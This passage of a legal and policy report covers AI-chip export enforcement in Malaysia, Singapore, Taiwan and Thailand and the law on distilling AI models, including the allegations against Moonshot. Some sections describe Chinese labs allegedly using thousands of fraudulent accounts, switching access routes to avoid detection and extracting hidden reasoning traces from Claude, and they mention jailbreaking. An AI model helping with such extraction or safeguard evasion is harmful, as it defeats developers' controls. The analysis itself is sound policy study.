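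The defendants include two former employees of Super Micro's Taiwan business and one from Nvidia's. They face charges of forgery and breach of trust because, according to Prior, exporting AI chips to China without permission is not a crime in Taiwan. Breach of trust applies to people who betray an employer's interests, so prosecutors can use it against insiders who help a smuggler, but it would be less useful against a company whose owner had approved the sale. Hamamoto reports that Taiwan has started to change its rules.

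Thailand has a 2019 law on trade in goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but the country does not appear to require a permit like Malaysia's or to have prosecuted anyone over AI chips. Thai companies appear in American cases as supposed buyers. Thai officials were reviewing the new US rule in November, The Nation Thailand reported.

### Getting evidence and suspects from abroad

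An American prosecutor who needs bank records from Kuala Lumpur usually makes a request for mutual legal assistance, which the Justice Department sends to its Malaysian counterpart. Malaysian officials then gather the evidence under their own law, sometimes with a court order. This can take months or years, and a government may refuse if the conduct is not a crime in its own country. Police can share tips more quickly, but prosecutors may still need a formal request to get records they can use at trial.

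Transit countries need American evidence too, as Singapore's experience with Super Micro shows. Shanmugam told parliament in April 2026 that US officials had not approached Singapore with information about any Singapore companies or people involved in the Super Micro indictment. Grand jury secrecy may have limited what US prosecutors could share. But to prosecute false statements made to American suppliers, Singapore needs those suppliers' emails and order forms.

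Extradition is harder still, because treaties generally require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but a request based only on ECRA could fail if local law had no matching offence. Adding a fraud charge can help, because lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime almost everywhere. A request also requires a charge. American prosecutors had not charged Alice Huang when she left Singapore, so they could not have asked for her extradition.

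Suspects who are safe from extradition at home may still be extradited from a country they visit. Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean, took part in a scheme that sent 6,000 American radio modules through Singapore to Iran, and some of the modules turned up in roadside bombs in Iraq. Indonesia detained him in 2014 at the request of the United States and extradited him in 2016. He pleaded guilty, and an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

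US officials can cut off a company's supplies even when they cannot arrest anyone. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two weeks before prosecutors unsealed charges describing Megaspeed's alleged role. The department can list a company without a trial, but a listing does little to recover chips that have already arrived, and the people behind the company can set up another one.

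The Megaspeed listing had more effect because Malaysia supported it. The Malaysian government told the operators of 117 approved data centre projects not to host the seven companies, lease them capacity or do business with them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia does not enforce the Entity List as law, but a listed company could now struggle to keep its existing machines running there.

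### The US threat and the replies

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Besides the trade measures against governments described earlier, it threatened to add foreign companies and people involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The warning does not specify whether a government that investigates evasion but has no suitable offence to charge would count as tolerating it.

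According to EconoTimes, President Trump said on 20 November that the United States would stop data centres from going to other countries because China would take them all. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them. The rule contains no such ban, and Trump said he had not yet briefed his officials.

Malaysia has the most to lose of the transit countries, because its data centre industry depends on American chips. Three days before BIS announced the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quoted banking executives as saying that about half of all financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled. The government first asked Washington what the licence requirements meant for data centres that serve other companies and promised to pass the answer on to operators, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification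 on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It also announced a review of chip shipments.

By 1 December the Malaysian government's tone had hardened. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", The News International reported. He wanted the United States to provide a list of importers. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing there.

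Johari's request is reasonable, because BIS will learn many buyers' names from licence applications and from the reports that sellers must file. ECRA makes licence information confidential but lets the Commerce Secretary release it in the national interest. Malaysia could also collect the names itself by extending its permit, which applies when chips leave or pass through the country, to imports. It would then learn who first received the chips, even when the seller never told BIS about the shipment.

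## The law on copying a trained AI model

American developers have accused several Chinese companies of copying their AI models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Export law largely doesn't apply, because no chips are transferred. Developers have to rely on contract, trade secret, copyright and computer misuse law, and courts have not yet decided whether distillation violates any of them.

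### Taking the weights and learning from the answers

A trained model is essentially a file of weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who takes that file can run the model without training it. To get the file, they would normally have to break into the developer's systems or have help from an employee.

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, without access to the file that stores the other model's weights. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has a model that is poor at algebra. It sends 10,000 algebra problems to Claude, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, and saves the worked answers. It discards those with wrong results and trains its own model on the rest until that model writes similar solutions. The company's model is now better at algebra but still has its own design and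 weights.

In the original form of distillation, a "student" model trains on the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 7 per cent and all other answers 3 per cent. The student therefore also learns which wrong answers are plausible. Commercial services usually return only the text of an answer. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the term "distillation" now covers training on such text and using a strong model to grade a weaker one's work.

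Distillation can be cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then trained one of Meta's models on them to build a small chatbot called Alpaca.

### What developers allege, and whether anyone has sued

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million more responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. In July, Stan reported that a White House official had accused Moonshot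 of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. No court has tested any of these claims.

Although large for a customer, the amounts are small for a training run. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Distilled answers could therefore refine a model but not replace its basic training.

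No developer is known to have sued a rival over distillation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, though some had suspended accounts. Sokhansanj mentions a recent suit that alleged trade secret theft through jailbreaking (prompting a model to get around its restrictions), but the parties settled before a judge ruled on the merits. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, but the case concerned former xAI employees, and a judge dismissed it in June 2026 (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

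A developer that did sue over distillation would have four main claims to consider:

| Claim | What the developer must prove | What it could win |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The defendant accepted the terms and broke them, causing a loss | Damages for the loss, and sometimes an order to stop |
| Trade secret misappropriation | The information was valuable because it was secret, the developer took reasonable steps to protect it, and the defendant got it by improper means | An injunction, plus damages based on the loss and the defendant's gain; more if the conduct was wilful and malicious |
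| Copyright infringement | The developer owns a protected work and the defendant copied it | An injunction, and damages or the defendant's profits |
| Computer misuse | The defendant intentionally got into a computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of qualifying loss in a year | Compensation and an injunction |

### Contract: who agreed to what

Breach is the easy part of a contract claim. Under OpenAI's terms, customers could not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had similar bans. A company that accepted such terms and then trained a rival model on the output has broken them.

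It is harder to show that a Chinese developer accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developer may get access through a reseller with thousands of accounts in other people's names, in which case the reseller accepted the terms. A developer that buys a ready-made set of questions and answers from a data broker may never have seen them. Anthropic could try to prove that the reseller was acting for the developer, or that the developer induced the reseller to break its contract, but it would need evidence of their dealings.

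Anthropic would also have difficulty proving damages. At $15 per million tokens, a common Anthropic price in 2025, 16 billion tokens of answers would have cost $240,000. If the account holders paid their bills, Anthropic received that money. Its real complaint is that it later lost customers to a cheaper rival, and a court may find that loss too speculative to award damages for it.

A developer that won its lawsuit would still have to collect the money. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced only a few American ones. A company such as Alibaba has business outside China that a creditor could pursue, while a smaller laboratory may have none. Arbitration would help, because both countries have joined the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitral awards.

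An American judge might also refuse to enforce the ban on copying. Federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims that would give a company control over text it does not own. On this ground, a federal appeals court in 2022 rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, just as Anthropic probably does not own Claude's answers. Courts disagree about which contract claims copyright law overrides, but Henderson and Lemley think terms that restrict competition are especially vulnerable.

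### Trade secrets: was it reverse engineering?

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means", so the act allows a company to buy a rival's product and take it apart to learn how it works. But the definition includes misrepresentation. Someone who opens accounts under false names to distill a model arguably engages in both reverse engineering and misrepresentation.

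According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, a court could compare strategic prompting to dismantling a product bought on the open market or to photographing the inside of an unfinished factory from a plane. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that photographers who took such aerial pictures of a DuPont plant had used improper means, although they had not trespassed.

The developer must first identify a secret. Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary answers don't qualify, because anyone with an account can get them. The best reply is in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles trade secret cases. On this theory, the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together. The owner spent billions of dollars producing it and lets customers use it only through a controlled service, so a distiller extracts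 something the owner never released.

*Compulife Software v. Newman* gives this theory some support. In that case, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against a company accused of mass-copying life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the defendant had allegedly collected enough of them to reproduce a valuable part of Compulife's database. Sokhansanj considers the case a poor match because it involved a private database and alleged copying of software code. Another difference is that collecting enough quotes reproduces the database, but training a student model on 16 million of Claude's answers does not reproduce Claude's weights.

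Newer allegations could strengthen the developers' position. When Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026, there was no evidence that distillers had obtained a model's full private reasoning, the hidden working it produces before it answers, but Sokhansanj accepted that such evidence would change the analysis. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic alleged that large numbers of requests were being used to extract reasoning traces. Anthropic responded by stopping users from editing a conversation's history, among other measures. If it can show that someone obtained reasoning it had deliberately hidden, its claim will be much stronger than one based on ordinary answers.

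Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, told the New York Times that no court has yet explicitly decided whether distillation violates the act. The firm quotes the interview in *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

### Copyright: a work without an owner

Copyright is the weakest of the four claims. The US Copyright Office requires a human author and will not register text that a machine wrote from a prompt alone. If anyone has rights in Claude's answer to an algebra problem, it is more likely the person who asked. OpenAI's terms also assign whatever rights it might have in the output to the user, and Anthropic's do the same for users who comply with its terms. A distiller who breaks Anthropic's terms may not receive its rights, but Anthropic would still have to show that it had some.

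Copyright protects the way something is expressed but does not stop anyone from copying a method. On that basis, Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering, since the distiller studies what the model does without seeing its code. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects even the model's weights, because an automated process sets these numbers and they are purely functional. Someone who stole a weight file might therefore escape a copyright claim, though trade secret law would still apply.

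Patents give developers no better protection against copying. The blog post *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* points out that a developer would probably have to prove that the new model's internal design falls within the developer's patent, and similar behaviour doesn't prove that. Google and other companies own patents on distillation, but Anthropic does not appear to.

In a separate dispute, authors and publishers have sued AI developers for copyright infringement over training on their work. Two California judges ruled in June 2025 that such training was fair use on the facts before them, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against ROSS, a defunct start-up that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court stressed that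 this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI suits. Like a distiller, ROSS used a rival's text to build a competitor, but people wrote Westlaw's summaries, so there was a copyright to infringe. In November, two publishers and a group of authors filed three more suits over books allegedly pirated to train xAI's model Grok (Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*).

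### Computer misuse: what happened after the block

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who logs in to an AI service normally and trains a rival model on its answers has therefore probably broken a contract but not the CFAA.

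The legal position changes once the developer revokes a customer's access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and switched internet addresses to get around a block. A federal appeals court held that its access after the letter was unauthorised. The facts would be similar if Anthropic closed a laboratory's accounts, told it to stay away and then found it using new accounts.

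The case is less certain when a distiller uses a fraudulent account that nobody has yet blocked. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a state website to get protected records. Courts may treat a distiller who invents a customer and pays for a new account differently, because the developer issued the password for that account.

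Anthropic would also have to link the accounts to a particular company, which resellers and false names make difficult. Compensation could be modest, because the Supreme Court read "loss" in the CFAA as concerning technological harm, such as damaged files. A developer could probably recover the cost of investigating the accounts but not its lost sales. Prosecutors do not need to show that the developer lost much, and they can seek up to five years in prison for a first offence committed for commercial gain, if they can get the defendant to court.

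This claim fits the alleged conduct best of the four, provided the developer can prove when it blocked access and that the same people came back.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, involved none of these difficulties. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and was setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

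The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They explained how to build systems for training models, so even this case did not involve taking a model's weights. But the information was plainly secret, Ding had access to it only as an employee, and he lived where an American court could try him.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial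 Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Each theft count carried up to ten years, and Ding received one year in September, according to the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026). He is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The acquittal matters for distillation because some officials describe distillation as a threat from the Chinese state. To convict a private Chinese laboratory of economic espionage, prosecutors would have to prove the same link to a government, as well as the theft of a trade secret.

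### Bills and sanctions

On 19 October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. They were his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and the investment firm MiraclePlus with three related partnerships, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions block the entities' property and prohibit nearly all transactions with them except imports of goods (entries reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026*, 2026). Beijing said it strongly opposed the sanctions (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

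The act applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from "significant theft" of American trade secrets. Officials could use it against a distiller without first winning in court, but they would have to treat a model's answers, or what the model has learned, as a trade secret. Sokhansanj warns that this treatment could carry over into private lawsuits and give developers a new property right that Congress never debated.

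In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. It considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act inadequate against large-scale distillation, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何映辰, 2026).

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April without opposition. It would authorise sanctions and create a public list of companies found to have extracted models. 何映辰 reports criticism that the bill's definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, so a company could change what conduct can be sanctioned by rewriting its own contract. Critics also object that the government could list a company based largely on an AI developer's claims. They want the bill to cover only cases that involve both deliberate account fraud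 and systematic extraction, to make officials publish a summary of the evidence, and to protect open-source work and security research.

Those changes would make the bill much easier to defend. A developer has a commercial interest in seeing a rival on the list, and most of the evidence would come from the developer's own account logs.

A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) calls on Congress to pass the House bill and on the government to add Chinese laboratories implicated in distillation to the Entity List. Zhou notes that the government had not listed any for that reason by mid-October.

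### Ordinary competition or theft?

Defenders of distillation can point to the AI industry's own practices. Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. Meta banned customers from using its Llama 2 model to improve rival models, then lifted the ban for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

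American developers also trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without permission, so it is hard for them to argue that learning from a novel is fair while learning from a chatbot's answer is theft. If they could forbid learning from chatbots, a few companies would control what everyone else may learn from machines that millions of people use. The Chinese technology expert Tian Feng calls this kicking away the ladder in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Tian also accuses Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly, although the article describes only a letter and a blog post.

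The 24,000 accounts are the first argument for calling distillation theft. An ordinary competitor does not need thousands of false identities, and a company that keeps creating them after being shut out knows that the owner has refused. The company also gets something worth far more than it pays for the answers. A developer spends billions of dollars finding out how to make a model reason well, and a rival that can copy the results for a few hundred thousand dollars has little reason to do such research itself. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) presents distillation as this kind of free-riding. If enough rivals did it, the original developer might not recover its costs. The US government adds that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards and could be used by a foreign military.

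The deception is the most convincing part of that argument, and existing law can already be used against some of it. The claim about lost investment is weaker, because companies in many industries lawfully copy what their rivals discovered at great expense, and legislators have set limits on patents and copyrights. Treating all distillation as theft would also implicate the Stanford students who made Alpaca and much of the American AI industry.

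It is still uncertain how much harm distillation does. DeepSeek had far fewer alleged exchanges with Claude than MiniMax, yet its models are among China's best, which suggests that a strong laboratory needs little distillation. However, The Business Times' source partly blamed safeguards against distillation for Z.AI's delay. Sokhansanj proposes that, before Congress creates stronger restrictions, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure how much distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether freely available models would help as much.

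## Telling a chip-export violation from a dispute over a copied model

American officials have accused Chinese developers of training on smuggled chips and of copying American models, sometimes in a single social media post. Different laws govern the two accusations, and evidence for one rarely helps prove the other.

| | Chip-export violation | Dispute over a copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Interest protected | National security and foreign policy | The developer's investment, its secrets and control of its service |
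| Act that breaks the law | Supplying a controlled chip to a barred place, buyer or use without a licence | Breaking the terms of use, getting a trade secret by improper means, or returning to a service after a block |
| State of mind | None for a BIS fine; wilfulness for a crime | None for breach of contract; knowledge or reason to know for trade secrets; intent for computer misuse |
| Who can bring the case | BIS or the Justice Department | The developer; the Justice Department for theft or hacking |
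| Proof needed | Which chip, where it went, who received it, and that nobody had a licence | Account logs tied to the defendant, dates of any block, and a loss or an identifiable secret |
| Penalty | Fines, forfeiture, export bans and up to 20 years in prison | Damages or an injunction; prison only in a criminal case |
| What happens to the model | Nothing automatic | A court may order the defendant to stop using it |

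A company could distil Claude on lawfully bought chips without breaking an export rule, or train an original model on smuggled GB300s without copying anyone. Only the government can enforce the EAR, so Anthropic could not sue Moonshot for using smuggled chips, even if those chips helped Moonshot take its customers. The government generally has five years to bring an export case, while a developer has three years from discovering a trade secret theft to sue, and two years to bring a civil claim under the hacking law.

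### What Kratsios alleged

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made both accusations against Moonshot on 22 July 2026, about a week after it released Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters and published weights. Besides alleging that Moonshot had obtained GB300s, Kratsios said it had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, to build K3. He described a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). His post combined five claims:

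| Claim | Governing law | Missing facts | Who could bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot "acquired" GB300 servers | The EAR's headquarters test | Who sold them, when, where they went and whether anyone had a licence | BIS or the Justice Department |
| It "accessed" GB300s in Thailand | The EAR, if Moonshot controlled the machines or someone supplied them for it | Who owned and ran the servers, and what the contract allowed | BIS or the Justice Department |
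| It "likely" trained models on them | The EAR, if Moonshot knew of an earlier violation or the model had a prohibited military use | Which model, which chips and what Moonshot knew | BIS or the Justice Department |
| It distilled Fable to build K3 | Contract and trade secret law | Whose accounts it used, when, and whether Fable's answers went into K3 | Anthropic; the Justice Department for trade secret theft |
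| It switched access methods to avoid detection | Computer misuse law | Whether Anthropic had already blocked it | Anthropic or the Justice Department |

The claim about acquiring servers is the most serious, because the headquarters test applies wherever the servers were delivered. BIS could fine the seller with little more evidence than an invoice, a delivery record and proof of who owned the buyer.

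Even if the claim about Thailand is true, it doesn't establish a violation, because "accessed" can mean renting chips as well as owning them, and renting was generally still lawful in July. The later analysis of K3's weights supports the training claim but cannot show who owned the chips.

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios offered no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's answers. AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to use them. A short gap makes it unlikely that Moonshot used Fable throughout K3's training, but it might have used Fable's answers in the last stage, when developers refine a model on a much smaller set of examples. Anthropic's account logs could help establish the dates.

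In February, Anthropic attributed exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Those exchanges took place at least five months before K3's release, so they suggest a pattern of behaviour but cannot show what Moonshot did with Fable.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The objection about evidence is stronger, because K3's innovations do not rule out distillation. A developer can train a model with an original design on another model's answers.

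### How Moonshot, Nvidia and Beijing responded

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com. China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

An Nvidia spokesperson had said earlier that the company operated on the basis that no loophole existed for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (方承業, 2026, *白宮指控月之暗面竊取美AI模型 疑經泰國繞道購輝達晶片*). That position matches BIS's reading of the headquarters test and would make it hard for Nvidia to argue later that it had thought such sales were allowed. Stan reports that Jensen Huang argued the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His argument is about what the policy should be, not whether Moonshot broke the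 existing rules.

### Whether smuggled chips make a model unlawful

A developer that trains a model on smuggled chips may have broken US export law by using them, but no US export rule makes the model itself unlawful for that reason. The EAR's General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, use, sell or service a controlled item if they know that someone has violated the rules in connection with it. If Moonshot knew that its servers had reached it unlawfully, training K3 on them could itself be a violation.

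A model's weights are a separate item from the chips used to train it, and the foreign direct product rule does not cover a model just because it was trained on chips that the rule covers. The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most powerful closed models under their own classification, ECCN 4E091, and a companion rule could have extended controls to weights trained abroad on advanced chips. BIS never enforced either, and it removed 4E091 in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

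That control would not have covered K3 anyway, because 4E091 excluded models with published weights. It also applied only to models trained with at least 100 trillion trillion operations. Unemployment Labs' best estimate was that K3 was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs. Running for three months at 35 per cent of their maximum 8-bit speed, 3,000 GB300 GPUs would perform about 41 trillion trillion operations. A run of the same length on 8,000 GPUs, the group's highest estimate, would slightly exceed the limit.

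In other areas of law, US regulators have ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. BIS has no comparable power under the EAR. If prosecutors convicted Moonshot under ECRA, they might claim its revenue from K3 as proceeds of the crime, but no court is known to have considered that argument. Even if a court accepted it, the government could not recall copies already downloaded around the world.

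A distillation case could put the model itself at more risk than an export case. If Anthropic proved that Moonshot had taken a trade secret, it could ask a judge to order Moonshot to stop using or distributing K3. Such an order would be hard to enforce in China, though it might affect American companies that hosted the model.

### Published and private weights

The EAR do not cover technology or software that its owner has made public without restricting further sharing. Publishing a model therefore usually takes its weights outside the EAR, though the model may not qualify if its developer forbids users to share the file. This exclusion is much older than the AI controls, and the end of 4E091 did not change it.

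BIS treated weights as technology when it created 4E091. If it still does, the current position is:

| Weights | Do the EAR cover them? | When an export needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | No | Never under the EAR |
| An American company's private version of K3 | Yes, if it sends them from the United States | For a listed recipient, an embargoed country such as Iran, or a prohibited use |
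| Claude's private weights | Yes | For the same recipients, countries and uses |
| A private Chinese model trained in China on smuggled GB300s | Generally no | Generally never, although the chips remain controlled |

The end of 4E091 matters most for models like Claude. Someone who stole Claude's weights and sent them to an unlisted commercial company in Shanghai might not need an export licence, because no export classification now specifically covers powerful models. Prosecutors would probably rely on trade secret law. This is odd because BIS requires a licence to send the same company a single GB300 tray, which is worth far less than the weights.

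### Using the Entity List against either kind of conduct

BIS can list a company without proving that it broke the law. Under section 744.11 of the EAR, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The section's examples include conduct that creates a risk of breaking the EAR, which readily covers suspected chip diversion.

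When BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in November, it cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had happened.

One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba denied that Apex ever diverted restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). It called the listing "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Anthropic has separately accused operators linked to Alibaba of distilling Claude, but BIS listed Apex over chips.

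Alibaba has few ways to get Apex removed. It can ask the interagency committee, but removing a company takes a unanimous vote, while adding one takes only a majority. ECRA also exempts BIS from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labour, which had argued that human rights abuses were not a valid ground for listing.

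Copying a model would be a less conventional reason for listing a company, though there is a precedent. In October 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker that the American company Micron had accused of stealing trade secrets. BIS reasoned that Fujian Jinhua's new production, probably based on American technology, threatened the survival of US companies that supplied military systems. Prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua days later. A judge acquitted it in 2024, but the acquittal did not by itself remove the company from the list.

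BIS could make a similar argument about Moonshot by claiming that distillation threatens American AI developers on which the military relies. Its case would be stronger with evidence of account fraud or military use than with a complaint about terms of service. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) examines BIS's reliance on the broad term "national security" after the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that courts, not agencies, should interpret ambiguous statutes. That decision may encourage challenges, but ECRA's limits on court review still apply.

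### What a listing would change for Moonshot

Moonshot already needs a licence to buy GB300s because it is headquartered in China. A listing would extend the licence requirement to ordinary computers and other American goods and technology. It would do little to stop distillation, because a reseller that gives Moonshot access to Claude provides a service and ships nothing.

Adding K3's developer to the Entity List would not ban the model either. American companies may still buy from a listed company, according to the reference page *Entity List*. BIS listed Zhipu, now Z.AI, in January 2025, saying its AI research supported China's military modernisation. Z.AI still publishes models, and Americans still use them. 方承業 reports that Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 for a hacking analysis after leading American models refused the task.

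Financial sanctions would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that blocking a Chinese laboratory's property could disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on its models. The article favours starting with the Entity List and moving to sanctions if distillation continues. It also acknowledges that the public evidence doesn't show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation, which is a good reason to establish the facts before imposing sanctions that would also hurt American users.

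### Bessent's warning and what followed

The same week Kratsios spoke about Chinese models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would examine open models from China for signs of intellectual property theft and could sanction those responsible. He also said officials had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to 方承業.

Bessent went straight from a claim that a company would normally bring to a penalty that the government can impose without a trial. Kratsios also blurred the distinction by combining chip smuggling and distillation in one accusation. A reader who finds the chip claim plausible may then accept the claim about Fable, even though it needs different evidence.

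A watermark in an AI model's text is usually a deliberate statistical pattern in its choice of words. Finding an American model's watermark in a Chinese model's answers would suggest that the Chinese developer had trained its model on the American model's output. It would not show how the developer got that output, some of which could have come from a data broker or from public websites, which contain a lot of AI-written text.

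The government had been moving toward a public accusation for months. Defense One (2026) reported that the government's April memorandum on distillation named no company. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

Penalties have been slower to follow. By June, an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Diplomacy seems to have mattered more than the evidence in that decision. 方承業 reports that the Commerce Department had still not drafted a plan to list Chinese AI companies when Kratsios accused Moonshot a month later.

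The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would put more pressure on officials to decide. It would give the government 180 days to identify companies that had extracted American models and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The interagency committee would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, but sanctions would remain optional. The bill was not among the three chip bills reportedly in the December text of the annual defence bill.

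Moonshot is not publicly known to have faced a criminal charge, BIS penalty, Entity List designation or lawsuit since Kratsios's post. The October sanctions over AI trade secrets concerned the Linwei Ding case. The November measures on remote access and Megaspeed addressed the supply of chips and did not require any finding about Fable.

American developers' own safeguards may have done more to limit distillation than the government has. A source for The Business Times partly blamed those safeguards for Z.AI's delay.
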